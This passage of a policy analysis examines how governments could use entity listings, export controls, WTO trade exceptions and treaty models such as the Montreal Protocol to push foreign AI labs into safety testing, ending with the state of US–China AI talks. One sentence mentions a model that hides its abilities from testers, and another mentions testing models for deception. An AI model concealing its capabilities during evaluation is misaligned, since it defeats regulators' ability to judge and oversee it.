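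The closest cases involve software that governments used against people. In 2019 the Commerce Department added the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii to its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware foreign governments had used against journalists and officials. Israel is a friendly country, so the list is not limited to companies from military rivals. All these cases concern deliberate abuse, not accidents or dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet.

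The legal test is broad enough to cover safety. A model that attacked American hospitals would clearly affect national security, and the department could probably list a developer that refused to fix it. The department can also list companies for obstructing inspections. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed an Indian trading company for sending American goods to Russia, and also cited the company's evasive behaviour during checks on where the goods had gone.

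### A way off the list

A listing can reward a lab for safe conduct only if that conduct changes the lab's chance of being on the list. The earlier formula needs a small adjustment to show this. A lab complies if

C < (s₁ − s₀) × L

C is still the cost of complying, and L is the cost of a listing to the lab. The chance of a listing is s₁ if the lab refuses and s₀ if it complies. Suppose testing costs $30 million and a listing would cost $200 million. The lab will test if that lowers its chance of being listed by more than 15 percentage points. If officials plan to list it anyway because of its links to the military, s₁ and s₀ are the same and the lab gains nothing by testing. DeepSeek is roughly in this position, since the committee approved its listing for reasons unrelated to safety.

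The Commerce Department can reward better conduct by removing a company from its blacklist, as it did with Sandvine, a Canadian company whose network equipment helped Egypt's government censor the internet and spy on its critics. The department blacklisted Sandvine in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company had left 32 countries, begun leaving 24 more and brought human rights experts into its leadership. Sandvine depended on Western customers and suppliers, so it wanted to get off the list much more than a Chinese lab would.

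Companies that break export rules by accident can also get off the blacklist. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another after they promised to improve their export compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*. Such removals are unusual, and Squire Patton Boggs describes the committee as historically reluctant to remove anyone.

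Export rules also offer a model for dealing with refused inspections. Since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can start moving that company to the Unverified List, a warning list with milder restrictions. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can start moving it to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry soon allowed more checks, and in December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

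A safety version could work the same way. A lab that refused to give testers access to a new model would receive a public warning and, after a fixed period, go on the Entity List. If it then allowed the tests, it would come off by a fixed date.

The unanimity rule for removal is a serious obstacle to using the list to get labs to accept testing. A lab could pass every test and stay listed because one department objected for other reasons. Officials could partly avoid this problem when they first list the lab, because adding an entry takes only a majority vote and each entry can set its own licensing policy. The entry could state that BIS will presume denial until the lab accepts testing and will then decide applications case by case. The lab would remain on the list, but it could buy again without a unanimous vote.

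The plan, like a safety condition on chips, is more credible for labs in countries that Washington doesn't see as rivals. Chinese labs have also seen American officials hold back approved listings to protect trade relations, so they might expect removals to depend on trade too.

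## Retaliation, trade law and agreements between states

American officials delayed listing DeepSeek partly because they feared Beijing's response. A state that acts against a foreign lab has to consider the lab's home government, which may be able to retaliate. Trade law also limits what states may do to each other's products, though less than it used to. States can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on safety rules and enforcing them together.

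### How China has responded

In July 2026, after Washington threatened sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry called the charges baseless. It said that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). That argument supports Moonshot's defense against claims that it distilled Fable 5, but not against claims about older Claude models. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited the American startups that had asked to keep using Chinese models. It promised "all measures necessary" if Washington substantially harmed Chinese interests.

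The ministry did not name any measures, but earlier disputes suggest what they might be. Three weeks after President Trump's August 2020 order against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Any sale of TikTok that included its recommendation system then needed Beijing's approval.

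China's strongest response so far involved rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, electric motors and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China announced new export controls in October 2025, ten days after Washington issued its affiliates rule for the Entity List. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American rule.

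One of the Chinese announcements copied the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export a foreign-made product if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Dutch company ASML was preparing for disruption. As part of a truce, China suspended this rule and Washington suspended its affiliates rule, which had closed a gap in the American blacklist. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the White House was still pressing China in September 2026 to restore rare-earth shipments to appropriate levels.

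China also blacklisted TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, in October 2025. TechInsights had examined Huawei's chips. An independent laboratory that tested Chinese models for a foreign regulator could face the same treatment, and several safety proposals depend on such laboratories.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The table also draws on AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI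 Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

| What a Chinese company wants to do abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export a large model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law | Prohibited |
| Export AI technology for generating malicious code | Prohibited |
| Export a model trained on "important data", whatever its size | Restricted |
| Export AI technology for finding software flaws, or designs for some advanced AI chips | Restricted |
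| Release technology as open source, or run its own computing centre overseas | Simplified licensing |
| Offer access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Share technology that is already public | Not covered |

The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes using a model through an online service from transferring the technology or running the model on servers abroad.

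This is a sensible place for a safety regulator to draw the line, because nobody can recall published weights. American export law does almost the reverse by excluding published software. If China's final rules require approval for each new open release, Beijing would be the only government with a formal way to stop a lab like Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model.

It is less clear whether Beijing would use it for that. Hacking appears to be the only dangerous capability among the AI entries, and officials would have to decide whether a general model that can also write attack code counts as technology for generating malicious code. Most of the other entries protect Chinese data and industrial secrets. The ministry said the draft did not target any country, and AsiaOne reports that it was partly meant to prevent AI-made malicious software from threatening critical infrastructure.

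The same controls could also serve as a countermeasure. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The American startups that asked Washington not to cut off Chinese models could lose access to future ones if Beijing imposed those limits.

### American objections to European rules

The United States has put pressure on allies over their technology laws too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Earlier sections discussed access to chips and restrictions on individuals as ways to enforce safety rules. Washington was using them to discourage other governments from regulating.

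ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, makes the economic case against the European laws in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. It points out that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under EU data protection law, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services. It also complains that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's competition rules for digital platforms.

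The comparison between fines and imports is weak evidence of discrimination. Fines depend on how much personal data a company handles and whether it breaks the law, and the largest American companies handle far more Europeans' data than most of their rivals. The AI Act's maximum fine for model providers is 3% of global revenue. The 7% maximum that ITIF also warns about applies to banned uses of AI.

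Even a weak argument matters if the US government acts on it. The European Commission might hesitate to fine an American lab, even if it could easily collect the money, because the fine might bring in a few hundred million euros while a retaliatory tariff could cost European exporters many billions. The US government has less reason to object to safety testing requirements than to competition or privacy law, especially since California requires similar reports from the same labs.

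### What a product is and how a company made it

The United States, China and the EU belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its rules, a member may not treat one member's goods worse than another's, or imported goods worse than similar domestic goods. Members also may not ban imports unless an exception applies.

Countries can fairly easily justify rules about a product's characteristics. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, accepted a French ban on asbestos, reasoning that the health risk helped to distinguish asbestos from safer substitutes. Rules about how a foreign company made a product are harder to defend if the process leaves no trace in it. In 1991 a trade panel objected to an American ban on tuna from countries whose boats killed too many dolphins, because the fishing method did not change the tuna itself.

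A rule requiring tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen applies to the product. A state could defend it well if domestic models had to pass the same tests. MacCarthy's proposal to test models from every country would fit trade law much better than a ban on Chinese models.

Trade law is harder to apply to AI models because the WTO has separate rules for goods and services. An API is almost certainly a service, but nobody has settled how to classify downloaded weights. In 2005, in a case brought by Antigua, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the American ban on online gambling broke a promise to keep the market open. It accepted that the ban protected public morals, but objected that American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet. A state that blocked foreign APIs over a danger it tolerated at home would face the same objection.

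### Shrimp and turtles

Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder, a grid with an opening that lets turtles escape, prevents most of these deaths. In 1989 Congress banned imports of wild shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles about as well as the United States did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

The US ban on shrimp imports concerned how the shrimp were caught, which made no difference to the shrimp themselves. The WTO's Appellate Body nevertheless held in October 1998 that the ban could fall under an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. The sea turtles that drowned in shrimp nets were endangered and migrated through American waters, which gave the United States a legitimate interest in how fishing was done elsewhere.

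The United States still lost the case because of how it had applied the ban. It insisted that other countries adopt essentially its own programme, even where other methods might work as well. It rejected shrimp caught with turtle excluders if the boat came from an uncertified country. It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. It gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries four months. Countries that failed certification received no hearing and no written reasons.

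The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and it negotiated with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. The negotiations had not yet produced a binding agreement, but the Appellate Body found that a serious attempt in good faith was enough.

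### A rule on how a lab trained its model

The EU's AI Act already regulates one part of how companies make models, by requiring providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever they trained the model. A safety regulator might want to go further and require labs to protect their weights from theft during training, or to test a model for deception before it is finished.

The shrimp case suggests that such a rule would have to cover domestic labs too, accept foreign methods that work as well, judge each lab rather than its country, and give a rejected lab reasons and a chance to reply. The state should also offer to negotiate with all the affected governments, including China's.

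The turtle rule relied on the exception for natural resources, which requires only that a measure relate to conservation. An AI safety rule would probably rely on the exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, which is harder to meet. A lab's home government could argue that testing the finished model would work just as well and restrict trade less. The regulator could answer that such tests might miss a model that hides its abilities and would not prevent theft of the weights.

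| Rule | What it concerns | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|---|
| Every model must pass a test for dangerous abilities | The product | Easiest to defend |
| Every lab must protect its weights and test during training | How the lab made the product | Defensible if flexible and even-handed |
| No models from China | Origin | Depends on the security exception |

### The security exception

Under WTO rules, a country may take any action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the country takes it during a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States says each country decides for itself when this exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel held that panels could check whether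 an emergency existed, but it left Russia a lot of room to judge what was necessary and ruled in Russia's favour.

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. Neither side has much to gain from a ruling, because the loser can stop it from taking effect by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint about European AI rules could reach a final decision, though a complaint against the United States probably could not.

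The security exception is also a poor basis for rules meant to prevent accidents. A government could call an unsafe French model a threat to its hospitals, but it would struggle to describe its relations with France as an emergency. The health exception is a better basis for a safety rule, and relying on the security exception would signal to the lab's home country that the dispute was about rivalry.

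### The Montreal Protocol

States face fewer legal problems, and have much more influence, if they agree on a rule first. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including those then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. Members also restricted products that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed outside therefore lost customers and suppliers as others joined. The treaty also gave poorer members ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their costs. A non-member that could show it was following the rules was exempt from the trade restrictions. The WTO's Appellate Body later asked the United States for something very similar in a dispute over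 shrimp imports.

Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty has ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it covers. Its trade restrictions contributed to this. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992 as its exports came under threat. But the treaty also succeeded because chemical companies had developed substitutes at a reasonable cost and governments agreed that the chemicals were harmful.

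Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-depleting chemicals, would work for chips and for access to hosted models, because both need a continuing supplier. They would work poorly for model weights, which can be downloaded without passing through customs. The protocol's members also considered restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided this was impracticable. Although an inspector can find the gas in a refrigerator, they can't tell from a circuit board which solvent cleaned it. A rule about products made with an unsafe AI model would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

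Violations of AI safety rules are also harder to detect than emissions of a banned gas. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one such gas were rising. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A lab that skips its safety tests leaves no similar trace, although large training runs do need a lot of chips and electricity.

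### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone. Member countries assess each other's laws and enforcement. Three times a year, the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them. A much shorter blacklist includes North Korea and Iran.

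When the Financial Action Task Force lists a country, banks do most of the enforcing by checking payments to and from it more carefully or refusing them. A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 it had removed them all. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 while it completed a 34-point plan.

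Countries change their laws to get off the lists, but whether this reduces money laundering is less certain. Partly for that reason, the task force now scores results as well as laws. The lists also mostly affect smaller economies.

A similar list for AI could name countries that host data centres or labs without supervising them. Cloud companies and chip exporters would check customers there more carefully, much as Malaysian data centres were told to avoid the firms on the American blacklist. The list could help if labs tried to move to countries with weak rules. It would do little about the United States and China, which host nearly all the frontier labs and are too important for banks or cloud companies to avoid.

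### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stricter system, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would check whether each government enforced agreed safety standards on the labs in its territory. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and would not sell them chips or other specialised inputs.

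If states assessed each other's AI regulators, they could avoid a problem that limits most of the levers a state can use alone, which is that its inspectors lack access to foreign labs. American inspectors can enter a lab in San Francisco, so France would only need to know that they were doing their job. The US Federal Aviation Administration already judges whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating more than two years later.

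A country outside the group has a reason to join if

A < m × T

Suppose, with invented figures, that adopting the safety regime would cost a country $500 million a year, and that losing access to all foreign AI chips and services would cost it $3 billion a year. If members refuse to supply non-members, the country should join once members control more than about 17% of that foreign supply. Fifty countries without chipmakers might not reach that share between them, whereas the United States and Taiwan together would far exceed it. The choice of founding members therefore matters much more than their number.

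*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies the idea to chips alone, through a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Members would first register every chip under a unique number, then track who held it and carry out random audits, and later add security features to the chips. The paper argues that this should be easier than controlling nuclear technology, because one to three companies dominate many steps of the AI supply chain, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. It accepts that the plan would make less sense if labs could reach the frontier with much less computing power.

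The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a model for an AI treaty, offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI treaty could fail in the same way with any country able to make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

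The United States is a different problem because it largely controls the supply chain, so other countries could not easily exclude it. It would have to agree to let outsiders judge its regulators. A ban on products from uncertified countries would also need to exempt careful labs in those countries, or it would repeat the mistake that lost the first shrimp case.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

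The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The governments planned the next exchange for November, according to their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

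Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to use the following meeting, in Shenzhen, to work on reporting risks to each other and exchanging standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The leaders met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

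Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, saying both sides had agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

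None of this obliges a lab to test anything or gives either country a right to inspect the other's labs. The incident channel could still be useful, for example if a Chinese model broke into American computers and Washington needed to know quickly whether it was an accident. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does commercial rivalry make an agreement harder?

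American chip controls became stricter three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and people draw opposite conclusions from that.

One view is that such measures make safety cooperation harder. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Beijing has also linked safety talks to other disputes. At the first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese diplomats complained about American technology restrictions. Two months later, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If Washington justified a new chip rule on safety grounds, Chinese officials would have good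 reason to suspect another attempt to hold their companies back.

Bessent takes the other view, that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition, and says America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. There is some historical support for his first claim. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and during those years Washington and Moscow signed several major nuclear weapons agreements. Export controls may even have given China a reason to talk, since it would gain if they were relaxed.

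The Cold War example shows that rivals can limit weapons while restricting trade. But American officials did not need to relax those restrictions to get the Soviet Union to sign, because each side mainly wanted limits on the other's missiles. If an AI agreement offered chips in exchange for inspections, Washington would have to lift some of its trade restrictions when China complied. Even a president who wanted to make that exchange would face opposition from Congress.

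The agreements so far have required little of either side, so they don't show whether a demanding one could last despite their rivalry. Hacking may be the easiest subject for a first test. The US government shut down Fable 5 over its ability to attack computers, and the Chinese government has now proposed banning exports of AI technology for writing malicious code. The two governments could compare how they test for hacking ability without giving up any chips.
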